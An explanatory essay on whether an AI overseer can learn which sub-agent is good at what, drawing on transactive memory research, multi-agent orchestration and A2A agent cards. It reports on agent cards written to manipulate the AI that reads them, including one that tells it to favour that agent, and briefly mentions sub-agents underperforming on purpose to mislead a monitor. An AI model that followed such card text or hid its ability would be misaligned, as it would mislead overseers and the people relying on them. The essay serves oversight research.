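# Transactive memory and whether an AI overseer can learn which sub-agent knows what from the outputs it happens to see

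## Transactive memory and the overseer of a group of AI agents

Transactive memory is a theory from social psychology about how people who live or work together divide the work of remembering. The psychologist Daniel Wegner developed it with colleagues from 1985 onward, at first to explain how intimate couples remember things. One partner might remember when the car needs servicing while the other remembers relatives' birthdays, and each knows what to ask the other. Together they can recall far more than either could alone. Researchers have since applied the theory to product development teams, air traffic controllers, anesthesia teams and many other groups.

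A similar problem now comes up when companies run groups of AI agents, which are language models that use tools and work through many steps on their own. One system, the overseer, assigns or monitors the work, and it can do this better if it knows which agent is good at what. People often learn this about their colleagues without asking, by watching them work and overhearing them. It is much less clear whether an AI overseer can learn it from the outputs it happens to see.

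### Wegner's theory

Wegner, Giuliano and Hertel set out the idea of transactive memory in a 1985 chapter on close relationships, and Wegner (1987), in *Transactive Memory*, tied it to older theories of a "group mind." Wegner, Erber and Raymond (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, explained it by comparison with computers. Some computers share memory by reading from and writing to one common store. People cannot do this, because nothing connects their brains, so they are more like computers with separate memories. Such computers can still share if each one keeps a directory, an abbreviated record of what the others hold. A person's directory likewise contains metaknowledge, which is knowledge about what someone else knows, and little of the knowledge itself.

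Wegner (1995) named three processes that keep a transactive memory system going. For example, Maria and Tom are a couple, and Maria has agreed to do the bills.

- Directory updating means learning who knows what. Once Maria takes on the bills, Tom makes a mental note that questions about money go to her. If he later sees her struggle with an insurance claim, he amends the note.
- Information allocation means getting new information to the person who should hold it. A letter arrives about a change in the electricity tariff. Tom does not study it; he leaves it on Maria's desk.
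- Retrieval coordination means planning how to find something in light of who knows what. When the landlord disputes January's payment, Tom calls Maria before he starts going through drawers.

Each process supports the others. Tom can pass the letter to the right person only if his directory is accurate, and passing it on makes Maria better informed about electricity, so the directory becomes a little more accurate. But Wegner and colleagues pointed out that if one partner takes over a subject without a clear handover, both may store the same facts, or neither may because each assumes the other has them. In their experiment, dating couples recalled about 31 items when left to their own habits and about 24 when the researchers assigned topics to each partner.

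Researchers can't directly observe people's mental directories of who knows what, so they usually infer them from how a team behaves. In *Measuring transactive memory systems in the field*, Kyle Lewis (2003) developed a 15-item scale for this purpose and tested it on 124 laboratory teams, 64 consulting teams of business students and 27 teams from technology companies. The scale measures three signs of a working system: specialization (members hold different knowledge), credibility (they rely on one another's knowledge) and coordination (they combine it smoothly).

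Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, later warned against reading these signs one at a time, because they point to a transactive memory system only when they appear together. A team might coordinate well simply because it follows a detailed plan or has a formal hierarchy. The same caution applies to AI agents, since most agent teams are formal hierarchies. Such a team can coordinate well even if no part of it holds information about which agent is good at what.

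### What an overseer can see

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a fairly typical deployment. When a user asks, for example, for the names of all board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a lead agent plans the work, splits it into parts and creates sub-agents to do them, typically three to five at a time and sometimes more than ten for complex research. Each sub-agent has its own context window (the text a model can consider at once), runs its own searches and sends its findings back. The lead agent combines the findings, decides whether it needs more, and passes the result to another agent that adds citations. On Anthropic's internal research tests, this system outperformed a single agent by 90%, though multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an ordinary chat.

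In this arrangement the lead agent is the orchestrator, which assigns the tasks. In Wegner's terms it handles information allocation, and it can get this wrong much as couples do. When early versions gave short, vague instructions, one sub-agent researched the 2021 shortage of automotive chips while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

According to Anthropic's documentation for developers, an orchestrator receives only a sub-agent's final message, while the intermediate tool calls and their results stay inside the sub-agent. If a sub-agent ran a dozen searches, misread two pages and then recovered, the orchestrator gets the answer with no record of the mistakes. Developers want this because, as Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* explains, every file and half-finished thought that stays in the main context slows the responses and adds to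 the cost. But much of what a human colleague would overhear is this kind of half-finished material.

An overseer can also be a separate monitor that watches the agents without assigning them work. In *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) call a similar role "diagnostic AI," meaning AI that monitors the behavior emerging from a group, and distinguish it from AI that assists individuals or coaches the group. The logs its operators provide determine what a monitor can see. With full logs, it can read the messages in both directions and each tool call and result, which is far more than the orchestrator gets. It may see much less if the logs are restricted. Anthropic tracks its research agents' decision patterns and the structure of their interactions, but does not monitor the contents of individual conversations, to protect users'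 privacy. A monitor with only that sort of data could count how often a sub-agent ran and measure how long it took, but could not judge whether its answers were good.

Unlike the monitor, the orchestrator can also try to fill gaps in its knowledge of the agents, because it assigns the tasks. It can send a tax question to an agent that has never had one and look at the answer. The monitor can observe only outputs that result from the orchestrator's assignments, so if the orchestrator never sends that agent a tax question, the monitor will never see it answer one.

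### The directory as a table

An AI overseer's directory can be defined exactly. If tasks are sorted into domains, such as tax law or database repair, each agent *a* has a true probability θ(*a*, *d*) of succeeding at a task from domain *d*. The overseer does not know these probabilities. Its directory is a table with a row for each agent and a column for each domain, and each entry holds an estimate of θ(*a*, *d*) and a measure of the estimate's uncertainty.

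A close counterpart in the human research is the model in *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations*, which is built from "task-expertise-person" units. Each unit links a kind of task to the expertise it needs and to someone who has that expertise. The model's measures of a transactive memory system include accuracy, which is whether members are right about one another's expertise, and sharedness, which is whether they hold the same picture of it. A single overseer has nobody to share that picture with, so sharedness does not apply and accuracy becomes the main concern.

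The running example is a firm with 20 agents whose work falls into 30 domains, so the directory has 20 × 30 = 600 entries. In this example, each agent keeps the same underlying model, instructions and tools from week to week, which gives the overseer something stable to learn about. Real deployments do not always work this way. Anthropic's research system creates new sub-agents for each query, so an overseer there would have to attach its entries to a combination of model, instructions and tools rather than to any one running copy.

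How uncertain the overseer is about an agent's ability matters as much as the estimate itself. Suppose the overseer puts agent 7's chance of success in tax law at 0.8, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 0.9, and agent 12's also at 0.8, but with a range from 0.5 to nearly 1. Agent 7 is the safer choice for an urgent filing, but the overseer would learn more from trying agent 12. A directory that stored only the estimates would not show this difference.

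An overseer could use such a table in three main ways. The most obvious is to assign work. When a task arrives, the overseer could look down its column and pick the agent with the best entry, perhaps sometimes trying agents whose entries are uncertain.

Another is deciding whose output to check, since checking everything is usually impractical. A simple rule is to multiply the chance of failure by its cost and start with the largest product. Suppose an agent with an entry of 0.95 prepares a tax filing in which an error would cost $10,000. The expected loss is 0.05 × $10,000 = $500. Another agent, with an entry of 0.5, drafts a newsletter in which an error would cost $200, so the expected loss is $100. The overseer should send the tax filing to the checker first, even though the agent preparing it is stronger. Without a directory, an overseer could rank the two jobs only by their stakes, and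 it would have to guess among jobs with equal stakes.

The third use of the directory is noticing when an agent's output does not match its recorded abilities. Suppose the directory lists agent 3 as having a 0.1 chance of success in database repair, with little uncertainty, and agent 3 then completes four difficult repairs in a row. If the entry is right and the repairs are independent, the probability of that run is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, so the overseer has reason to look for an explanation. Perhaps somebody has swapped the underlying model, the agent got the answers from elsewhere, or it had been performing below its ability until then. If the entry is instead empty, so that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the probability of four successes in a row is 1 in 5. The overseer then learns something about agent 3 but has no grounds for suspicion. This use is the most demanding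 of the three because an anomaly only stands out against a well-supported entry.

### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

The basic structure of transactive memory carries over well to a group of AI agents. Wegner drew a comparison with computers that have separate memories, and sub-agents with separate context windows are very like those computers. An overseer needs some record of which sub-agent holds what in order to use it.

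The biggest difference is that human transactive memory is mutual. Tom and Maria each keep a directory of what the other knows, and both act on them. Lewis and Herndon argue that this mutual reliance lets members deepen their own specialties, so the group's knowledge becomes more differentiated over time. They therefore object to the common shorthand for a transactive memory system, "a shared understanding of who knows what," because it omits the actual division of knowledge and the processes that keep it in use. By their standard, an overseer with a perfect directory would still have only one part of a transactive memory system.

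Mutuality also gives people a way of correcting errors that an overseer lacks. If Tom wrongly believes that Maria knows about gardening and keeps asking her about it, she may well read up on the subject and make his belief true. A sub-agent that answers tax questions for a month gets no better at tax law unless someone retrains it or it keeps notes that it can use later. The overseer's mistaken belief about a sub-agent therefore stays wrong until the overseer sees evidence against it. But a stable ability is easier to measure than one that changes in response to the measurer's beliefs.

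*The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (Meske, Hermanns and Brachten, 2026) found a similar one-sidedness between people and AI in interviews with 14 knowledge workers who used generative AI at least several times a week. The workers had a working sense of what the AI was good for. The AI picked up some information about a worker's expertise during a conversation, but lost it when a new one began. One participant compared the relationship to that of a boss and an employee. The study is small and relies on self-reports, and AI products differ in how much they retain between sessions. Still, it suggests that an AI overseer, though in the boss's position, would forget what it had learned about its sub-agents unless its builders gave it memory that lasts between sessions.

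Members of a human group have different educations and careers, but the sub-agents in an AI system may all be copies of one model that differ only in their instructions, their tools and what they have read during the task. Many rows of the directory will then be nearly identical, and a good overseer would record them that way instead of inventing specialists. Motives also affect what an overseer can learn. Lewis and Herndon note that research on transactive memory has tacitly assumed that members want to share what they know, and they cite work suggesting that experts whose goals conflict might not. An overseer whose job includes catching misbehavior can hardly assume cooperation, since an agent's output might understate what it can do.

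AI researchers have given the term "transactive memory" several meanings. Kim, He and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, use it for a shared repository of agents' past work that other agents can search. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) uses it mainly for a running summary that a group of agents shares. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) is closer to Wegner's usage, since there the term covers stored profiles of what each agent can do, which the system consults when it assigns roles.

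### Where entries come from

Wegner and colleagues listed several ways partners fill in their directories. People start with stereotypes as defaults for strangers. They agree on responsibilities, as Maria did with the bills. They infer each other's expertise from what they reveal, so someone who learns that a partner likes the zoo may guess that the partner knows about animals. They also notice who had access to the information. For example, whoever took the phone call about the party probably knows when it starts.

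An AI overseer has four sources for an entry. The first is declaration, where an agent or its provider states what the agent can do, for instance in a machine-readable file called an agent card. The second is the assigned role. If a developer has set up an agent as the code reviewer, the overseer may presume that it reviews code competently. The same text often supplies both the declaration and the role. Anthropic's documentation tells developers that Claude decides whether to call on a sub-agent from the written description they supply. However, a role is weaker evidence about an agent than about a spouse. Maria learns from the bank statements she regularly sees while doing the bills, but an agent assigned to review code may receive nothing more than a line in its instructions.

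The overseer can also set a probe, a task meant to find out what the agent can do. Finally, there is incidental exposure, which means seeing an agent's output in the course of other work.

These sources differ widely in how much extra work they require. Declarations and roles could fill all 600 entries of the running example on the first day, but those entries would be untested claims. Probes provide direct evidence, but even one probe per entry takes 600 test tasks, and replacing the model behind one agent means repeating 30 of them. Incidental exposure requires no extra tasks because the agents are doing the work anyway, though someone or something still has to judge whether each output was good. A monitor that cannot assign tasks cannot set probes, so incidental exposure is its only way to test whether the declarations and roles are accurate.

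## How people learn who knows what by watching and overhearing

People who work side by side learn what their colleagues are good at. Much of the experimental evidence comes from 1990s studies in which students assembled radios. Later studies examined couples, employees who could read each other's messages, and simulated teams.

### Training together and training apart

In *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) put 90 business students into groups of three and had them build the AM part of a radio from a kit with dozens of components. Half of the groups trained together on one practice radio, while the members of the other groups each trained alone. In both cases, an experimenter demonstrated the assembly, let the students practice for up to 30 minutes, and then pointed out their mistakes. A week later, all the students worked in groups,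 with seven minutes to write down the procedure from memory and up to 30 minutes to build a radio without notes.

Moreland, Argote and Krishnan described the results and two further experiments in a chapter of *Theory and Research on Small Groups* (Tindale, Heath and colleagues, 1998). Groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made about 60% fewer assembly errors, though they were no faster. Two judges watched videotapes and rated the groups for specialization, coordination and credibility, the same three signs that Lewis's scale measures. Groups that had trained together scored higher on all three. When the researchers controlled for these scores, the type of training no longer predicted the number of errors.

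That analysis has two weaknesses. The judges rated the same sessions in which the groups made their errors, so a group might have looked well coordinated simply because its work on the radio was going well. One of the two judges also knew what the researchers expected to find.

A follow-up with 186 students tested whether training together just makes people comfortable with each other, or teaches them general lessons about working in groups. Some students trained alone and then did a team-building exercise with their new group. Others trained in groups, then moved to new groups that included none of their former training partners. The team-building and reshuffled groups did no better than groups whose members had trained alone, while groups that trained together and stayed together made about half as many errors. The students seem to have learned about particular people, which didn't help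 them work with anyone else. An overseer would be in much the same position if someone replaced the models behind its sub-agents.

Neither experiment measured what members knew about each other, so the researchers ran another with 78 students. A week after training, the students rated and ranked everyone in their group on how much of the procedure each person would remember, how fast they would build a radio and how many errors they would make. Each student then built a radio alone, and the researchers compared the results with the ratings. Students who had trained together judged each other more accurately and agreed more about who was good at what.

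This experiment is the most useful of the three for thinking about an overseer, because it compares directory entries with measured ability. But the students who trained individually had almost no information about each other's abilities. They practiced in the same room but were told not to talk or watch each other. The experiment therefore shows only that exposure is better than guessing.

The students who trained together did more than watch and listen to one another. They could ask each other questions and divide up the work, and the experimenter told them what they had got wrong. If the experimenter pointed out a misplaced transistor in a group's practice radio, anyone who remembered who had put it there learned something about that person. Often nobody tells an AI overseer what its sub-agents got wrong.

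### Written information in place of exposure

If training together works because people learn about each other's skills, then telling them about those skills should work too. Moreland and Myaskovsky (2000) tested this with the same radio task, as Ross (2011) describes in *A Social Relations Analysis of Transactive Memory in Groups*. In some groups, members trained alone but received written information about everyone's skills before the test. These groups performed as well as groups that had trained together, and they showed about as much of the behavior that suggests a transactive memory system.

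A directory of who knows what seems to work just as well when people get the information in writing as when they pick it up by watching and overhearing each other. This is mostly good news for AI systems, because one overseer could watch the agents, write down what it learned, and give those notes to another overseer that had never seen them work.

However, Moreland, Argote and Krishnan planned to collect the written information during the training sessions and have the experimenter pass it on. That makes it much more like a test report than a provider's agent card, because somebody had observed the students, even if their teammates had not. The result therefore shows that a written record of good evidence can replace exposure, but not that a declaration can.

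The directory in this experiment was also small enough to fit easily on a sheet of paper. It covered three people and a few radio-building skills, and those skills had only a week to change. The directory in the running example has 600 entries, and a written copy would go out of date whenever someone changed an agent's model or tools. Somebody would have to revise it each time, whereas people who keep working together get fresh evidence of each other's skills without trying to.

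People also act on information about a partner they have had no chance to check. In a study by Andrea Hollingshead (2000), which Ross also describes, university clerical workers learned words from several categories of clerical work. Each believed that a partner was learning them too, but the partner did not exist. The workers remembered more words from their own area when they thought the partner's expertise differed from theirs.

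Hollingshead (2001), in *Cognitive Interdependence and Convergent Expectations in Transactive Memory*, then varied incentives as well as expectations. Some participants expected a partner with similar knowledge, and others expected a partner with different knowledge. The four incentive schemes differed in how much a participant's payoff depended on recalling the same information as their partner or different information. People specialized most when their expertise differed from their partner's and they had a reason to remember different things, and they overlapped most when their expertise was similar and they had a reason to remember the same things.

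These experiments make it harder to judge from behavior alone whether a directory is accurate. The clerical workers adjusted what they learned to suit a person who was not there. So a team that divides its work neatly may have accurate beliefs about its members or wrong ones that everyone acts on.

### Couples, strangers and the cues they use

Dating couples have had far more exposure to each other than students who spent an hour together. In *Retrieval Processes in Transactive Memory Systems*, Hollingshead (1998) had pairs answer questions by pooling what they knew. Couples working face to face did better than strangers doing the same, partly because couples were better at working out which partner was right when only one had known the answer beforehand.

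Couples who worked through a computer conferencing system, though, did worse than couples who sat together. In a second experiment, couples scored higher when they had either nonverbal cues or paralinguistic ones, such as tone of voice, than when they had neither. Some of what looks like knowledge of a partner's expertise may therefore be skill at reading the partner in the moment. If Maria knows how Tom sounds when he is bluffing, her directory can be fairly vague about what he knows, because she can fill in the rest as he speaks. An overseer that receives only a sub-agent's written answer has no tone of voice to read, so it has to rely more on what its directory already contains.

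Cues can also mislead people who know each other less well. Ross reviews experiments by Littlepage and colleagues in which group members took the most talkative people for experts, although talking more was not associated with expertise. Henry and colleagues (1996) asked people how they had decided who in their group was most accurate. They most often cited relevant background information, then sound reasoning, then how confident the person seemed. Several studies found that groups identify their experts with moderate accuracy, and others found that they do it poorly. Ross suggests that how long group members had spent together may explain the difference.

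Talking can interfere with a directory that already works. In *Communication, Learning, and Retrieval in Transactive Memory Systems*, Hollingshead (1998) had dating couples and pairs of strangers learn words from six categories and later recall them together. Couples remembered more than strangers when partners could not talk while learning, but less when they could. According to Ross, the couples who talked divided the categories without relying on what they knew about each other's expertise. Wegner and colleagues found a similar effect when they assigned topics to couples, but here the couples chose the division themselves.

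People who recall something together usually remember less than the same number of people working separately, which psychologists call collaborative inhibition. *Meta-Analysis of Collaborative Inhibition Moderation by Gender, Membership, Culture, and Memory Monitoring* (2024) found that this loss disappears among couples and friends but persists among strangers and acquaintances, and suggests transactive memory as a possible reason. If that is right, the result for acquaintances is discouraging, because they have had a little incidental exposure to each other. But friends and couples differ from acquaintances in many other ways, including how much they like each other.

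People who have spent time together may still not use what they know about each other's expertise. Ross studied 132 groups of engineering students and seven groups of working engineers. In groups whose members had spent more time together, people agreed to some extent on who the experts were. Yet people mostly sought knowledge from either everyone in the group or nobody, which a good knowledge of who knows what should make unnecessary. Members of the better-performing groups were more likely to rely on their relationships with particular colleagues.

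### When employees can see each other's messages

In the radio experiments, people learned about each other by doing a task together, whereas someone who overhears an exchange takes no part in it. *Ambient Awareness* (Leonardi, 2013) reports a field experiment on something close to overhearing, run at a large financial services firm.

Leonardi compared two matched groups of employees, only one of which got access to an internal social networking site for six months. Employees on the site could see the messages their coworkers sent each other. An employee who saw a colleague answer questions about mortgage rules, for example, could infer that the colleague knew about them, and could also see who had asked.

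The group with the site became 31% more accurate about "who knows what" and 88% more accurate about "who knows whom." The other group did not improve on either measure. Employees who used the site also came to agree more about who knew what and whom. They gained an awareness of the exchanges around them that Leonardi calls "ambient awareness."

These percentages are relative improvements, so they don't show how accurate people became. If employees started at 40% accuracy on both measures, a 31% gain would bring them to about 52%, and an 88% gain would bring them to about 75%. People could still be wrong about a great deal after six months of visible messages.

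The two figures probably differ because a visible message shows directly that its sender knows its recipient, while observers have to infer from the content whether the sender is good at the subject. An AI monitor whose logs leave out message content would have evidence only of who knows whom.

The comparison group strengthens the evidence that the site caused these gains a good deal. If people had improved only because six months had passed, the whole firm had changed, or they had practice answering the researcher's questions, both groups should have improved.

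But the study had only one group with the site and one without, both in the same firm, and it did not assign individuals to them at random. A new manager or a large joint project in just one group could also have taught its members about each other. Matching makes such groups alike in the characteristics the researcher compares, but it cannot protect against differences that arise later. Having many employees in each group would not solve this, because such an event can affect the whole group.

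The site let employees talk to each other as well as read other people's conversations, so some of the improvement may have come from direct contact. Leonardi's explanation, that people learned by observing their coworkers' exchanges, fits the results well, but the experiment gives better evidence for the effect of having the site than for the effect of overhearing alone. A cleaner test would let one group read and write messages, let another only read them, and spread both conditions across many teams.

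### Simulations of direct and indirect learning

In a simulation, researchers can switch overhearing on and off while keeping everything else the same. Singh, Dong and Gero (2009), in *Exploring the Role of Social Learning on Team Mental Models*, built a team of software agents that start out knowing their own abilities but nobody else's. Each agent keeps a score for every teammate on every type of task:

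score = (times the teammate performed the task) / (times someone gave the teammate the task)

The counts start at 1 and 2, so every score begins at 1/2. If the teammate performs the task, both counts go up by one and the score becomes 2/3. If it refuses, only the bottom count goes up and the score becomes 1/3.

Some agents update these scores only from their own dealings, while others also use what they observe. If agent A sees agent E perform a task, A concludes that E can do it. If A sees C pass a task to D, A concludes that C cannot do it and that D may be able to. In some simulations, each agent has a one-in-three chance of being too busy to notice what is happening around it.

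As expected, agents that could observe learned more about their teammates, but how much they learned depended heavily on how the team was organized. In one comparison, teams had 15 agents and 10 types of task, so each agent's directory had 150 entries. When Singh and colleagues divided the team into three specialized groups, agents replaced the starting scores in only about 10 entries (6.9%) with real information. When tasks could go to anyone in the team, they replaced about 64 (42.5%), even though agents mainly observed members of their own subgroup. The two setups also differed slightly in how many agents could do each task, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

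The specialized groups got the job done with fewer messages, which was part of the problem because it gave them fewer chances to learn. Singh and colleagues noticed a related effect when a team stayed together for a second project. Agents kept giving work to experts they had already found and never discovered that others could do it too. The researchers suggested rotating tasks early on, although this would reduce performance somewhat.

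A later paper from the same group, *Computational studies to understand the role of social learning in team familiarity* (Singh, Dong and Gero, 2012), found that both direct and indirect observation helped agents learn what others knew. But teams benefited only if enough members were already familiar with each other, and more complex tasks required more familiarity. *Social learning in design teams* (Singh, Dong and Gero, 2013) found that indirect communication did more to build transactive memory than to coordinate the task at hand. A team that judged overhearing by its immediate effect on the work would therefore undervalue it.

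These simulations make observation easier than it is in practice. In the 2009 model, an agent either can do a task or cannot, and it refuses tasks it cannot do, so seeing it perform a task once shows that it can. But a language model asked a tax question it can't answer may well give a confident wrong answer, and an observer that counted this as a success would wrongly raise the model's score for tax knowledge.

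Overheard information can be useful even when some of it is wrong. McCrossan and Samipour-Biel (2024), in *Who knows what?*, simulated 240 teams under eight conditions, with 100 exchanges per team. In some teams, members' knowledge overlapped, which makes it harder to tell who the expert is. To the researchers' surprise, these teams built better directories when they overheard inaccurate information than when they overheard nothing. The work is a student poster, and its result depends on how the simulated agents handle errors, but simple arithmetic shows why it is plausible.

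Suppose you need to know whether Ana or Ben is the expert on pensions, and at first you think each is equally likely. You overhear remarks that point to the right person 70% of the time. If one remark points to Ana, the chance that she is the expert rises to 70%. If three independent remarks all point to her, it rises to

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.343 / 0.370 ≈ 93%.

Each remark has a substantial chance of being wrong, but together they are quite informative, but only if they are right more often than not and their errors are independent. If all three people are repeating the same rumor, their remarks count as one, and your confidence should stay at 70%. If the remarks are right only half the time, you learn nothing from them, and if they are usually wrong, taking them at face value is worse than ignoring them.

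AI teams may not meet the independence condition. If several sub-agents are copies of the same model, they may make the same mistake about another agent's work. An overseer that treated their opinions as independent would become too confident.

Team size is another obstacle. Mell, van Knippenberg and van Ginkel (2013) report in *The Catalyst Effect* that Palazzolo and colleagues (2006) found that as teams grow, they communicate less in the ways that help members learn about each other. Exposure worked in the three-member radio groups and in the couples, but it may not work as well in a firm with 20 agents. One possible solution is to have a single member keep track of what everyone knows.

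### One member who knows who knows what

An AI overseer may hold its system's only directory of which sub-agent knows what. Mell and colleagues tested a human version of this arrangement with 112 teams of three students.

The students played consultants who had to rank five new food products by profitability for each of two clients. No one had all the information. One item might reveal that a product contained a certain substance, and another that a new law would limit the substance's use. Neither looks important alone, but together they mean the company will soon have to stop selling the product.

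The researchers varied who knew where the information was. Every team received five facts about which member had extra information on which subject. One student got all five in centralized teams, while each student got one or two in decentralized teams. The researchers also varied whether related items started out with the same person or different people.

| Related information | Who held the directory | Average score (maximum 24) | Targeted questions |
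|---|---|---|---|
| With different people | One member | 11.00 | 8.11 |
| With different people | Spread across the team | 8.62 | 5.03 |
| With the same person | One member | 12.00 | 5.86 |
| With the same person | Spread across the team | 13.69 | 5.69 |

When different people held related information, teams did better if one member had the whole directory of who knew what. When the same person held related information, decentralized teams scored somewhat higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

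The videotapes suggest why. When related items were spread across members, centralized teams asked more targeted questions, meaning questions aimed at a particular kind of information, such as "Are there any legal issues with this?" Teams that asked more of these questions discussed and combined their information more thoroughly, and those teams made better decisions. Mell and colleagues think the central member set an example that others followed. When one person already had all the facts about a product, the team had less need to ask, because that person could work out the answer and report it.

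The evidence for the central member's advantage is moderate and could use replication. The gap of 2.38 points is about half a standard deviation, and it was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction. However, the researchers had predicted that direction, and the interaction between the two conditions was significant on an ordinary test.

The experiment suggests that a directory is most valuable to an overseer when a job requires facts from several agents and no agent alone would recognize its own facts as important. If one sub-agent reads a product's formula and another reads the new law, both may leave out the detail that matters. An overseer that knows who has read what can ask both of them.

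Mell and colleagues also argue that concentrating this knowledge can save effort. When there are many people and subjects, and both keep changing, it may be better for a few members to maintain a good directory than for everyone to keep their own current. However, the central students did not have to learn their directory by watching anyone, because the researchers gave it to them in writing, with every entry correct.

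## Declared capabilities and what they are worth before any output is seen

An AI overseer can also start with a written directory, because companies that provide AI agents usually publish descriptions of them. These descriptions may be wrong, unlike the list that Mell and colleagues gave their students. The overseer has to decide how much to trust the descriptions before it sees any output, and how quickly to revise that trust afterwards.

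### Agent cards and how an orchestrator reads them

The agent card is a prominent format for these descriptions. It is part of the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that lets agents from different companies find each other and hand over tasks. Google released the protocol in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organizations back it, and companies use it in supply chains, financial services and mobile phones.

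The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires a card to give the agent's name, a description, a version number, the addresses where it accepts tasks, the kinds of input and output it handles, and technical features such as whether it can stream its answers. The card must also list the agent's skills, each with a name, a description and some keywords, and the provider can add example requests. The specification's sample card is for a route-planning agent. One of its skills is finding the best driving route in current traffic, and one example request is for a route to San Francisco's airport that avoids tolls.

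An orchestrator uses a card in roughly this way:

1. It gets the address of a possible agent from a user, a catalog or its own settings.
2. It downloads the card, which normally sits at a fixed location on the provider's website.
3. Its software copies the descriptive text into the context window of the orchestrator's language model.
4. The model compares that text with the task and decides whether to use the agent.
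5. The software sends the task to an address on the card and waits for the result.

Because no human review is required, the skills list has a lot of influence over which agent gets the work. In *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) tells developers that the example requests are "closer to product copy than to documentation."

The most important omission for an overseer's directory is a success rate. The specification describes skills as things the agent is "likely to succeed at," and Google Cloud's *AgentCard* page, which documents a shortened version of the card, uses "highly likely." Neither defines a numeric field for the rate. The card also has no field for the underlying model, so a provider could replace the model without changing the skills list.

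The protocol also doesn't define a common vocabulary of skills. One provider might use "financial documents" to include tax filings while another means only invoices, and the orchestrator's model has to guess which of the directory's domains each phrase belongs to. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a specification for finding and governing agents, also warns that matching a request to a declared skill cannot prove that the agent has it.

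### What a signature proves

A provider can sign its card cryptographically, though the protocol does not require it. The provider puts the contents into a standard form, so that spacing and order make no difference, and signs them with a private key. The orchestrator puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone altered the card along the way, for example by changing the address that receives tasks, the check fails.

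If the check succeeds, the card has not changed since the holder of the key signed it. The orchestrator must still identify that holder. A signature can include a link to the public key, so an impostor could sign a forged card with its own key, link to that key and pass the check. One remedy is to keep a list of known companies' keys. Even then, as Ghumare notes, the orchestrator's operator must decide separately whether to trust the company with the work.

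A signature also doesn't make the claims on the card true. If a company exaggerates its agent's skill in tax law and signs the card, the signature is still valid.

Some proposals would add further checks. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system, modeled on the management of internet domain names, in which registries verify who is registering an agent and then publish its card. Its three authentication levels all concern identity, and none tests whether the agent can do what its card lists. *TessIndex* (2026) proposes verifying the capability claims themselves and issuing tamper-resistant receipts. Such a receipt would be much more useful to an overseer than a signature, provided that the tests resembled the overseer's own tasks.

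### Manipulated cards

A language model reads the card, so the card's author can try to influence the model as well as inform it. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) describe three broad aims such an author might have: getting an agent chosen over its competitors, misrepresenting what it can do, and evading automated checks. They searched 36.1 million internet domains for cards and found 310 valid ones.

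This is a surprisingly small number for a protocol with so many backers. Much of its use is probably private, since the A2A Project's *agent discovery* page describes company catalogs and cards that developers load directly into their software. Cards inside companies may differ a good deal from the 310 public ones.

Two people read all 310 cards and labeled 282 of them benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious. The malicious card included a sentence directing its readers to recommend that agent above its rivals. They judged only the text of the cards, so a benign label means that a card did not appear to manipulate its readers. The agent might still be bad at its job.

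The researchers then gave nine AI models the task of spotting untrustworthy cards. For one test, they had a language model write 260 manipulative cards. For another, they used the 310 real cards and treated the 28 suspicious or malicious ones as untrusted. Five of the nine judges show how widely the results varied:

| AI judge | Synthetic manipulative cards detected | Real untrusted cards detected | Real benign cards wrongly flagged |
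|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 89.3% | 5.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9% | 100% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.8% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Phi-4 | 42.7% | 100% | 46.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 25.8% | 96.4% | 14.9% |

Scores on the synthetic cards ranged from 25.8% to 92.3%, but they can't show whether a judge is usable. All 260 cards were manipulative, so a judge that called every card malicious would have scored 100%. The scoring was also strict, since calling a malicious card only suspicious counted as a miss.

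The real cards are more informative about false alarms. Phi-4 flagged every untrusted card, but an overseer that relied on it would also have rejected nearly half of the benign ones. GPT-5.5 did much better, but 14 of the 39 cards it flagged were benign. It did best when the researchers inserted manipulations into copies of 60 benign real cards, detecting 97.0% of the altered cards and wrongly flagging only one of the 60 originals.

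Newer models may well detect manipulation better than these nine. But even a perfect detector would accept a card whose provider sincerely but mistakenly believes that its agent is good at tax law.

### When honest cards fail

Honest descriptions can also send work to the wrong agent. *Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration* (Trombino, Pecorella and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee whose badge doesn't work. In many companies the office management team handles badges, but the office management agent's description mentions only things like desks, monitors and meeting rooms, while the tech support agent's mentions computer malfunctions and application errors. The orchestrator will often pick tech support because "doesn't work" sounds technical.

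Here one description is vague and the two overlap. Descriptions also go out of date, for instance when an agent gains new documents and nobody updates its description. Trombino and colleagues argue that fixing these problems with longer descriptions does not scale. To anticipate every question, the orchestrator would need something close to a copy of each agent's knowledge, including material that the agent should keep private.

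Their alternative is to ask the agents when the descriptions leave the orchestrator unsure. The orchestrator first checks whether it has recently handled a similar question, and if so, it chooses the same agent again. Otherwise, its model scores each agent from the descriptions. If the top score is high enough, that agent gets the question. If not, the orchestrator sends the question to all the agents at once, and each searches its private documents and replies only whether it can help. If several can, the orchestrator may ask the user to choose. It then stores the choice for next time.

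Trombino and colleagues call this "probing," although the agents do not perform a task. Each reply is a new declaration that the agent makes for one question after looking at the relevant documents.

The test of the method used seven agents for corporate departments such as legal, sales and accounting, and 140 questions, 20 for each agent. The short agent descriptions were generic and about 120 characters long. The long ones were about 1,000 characters and summarized each agent's documents.

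| How the orchestrator chose | Short descriptions | Long descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| From descriptions alone | 43.6% correct | 68.6% correct |
| By also asking the agents when unsure | 87.1% correct | 95.0% correct |

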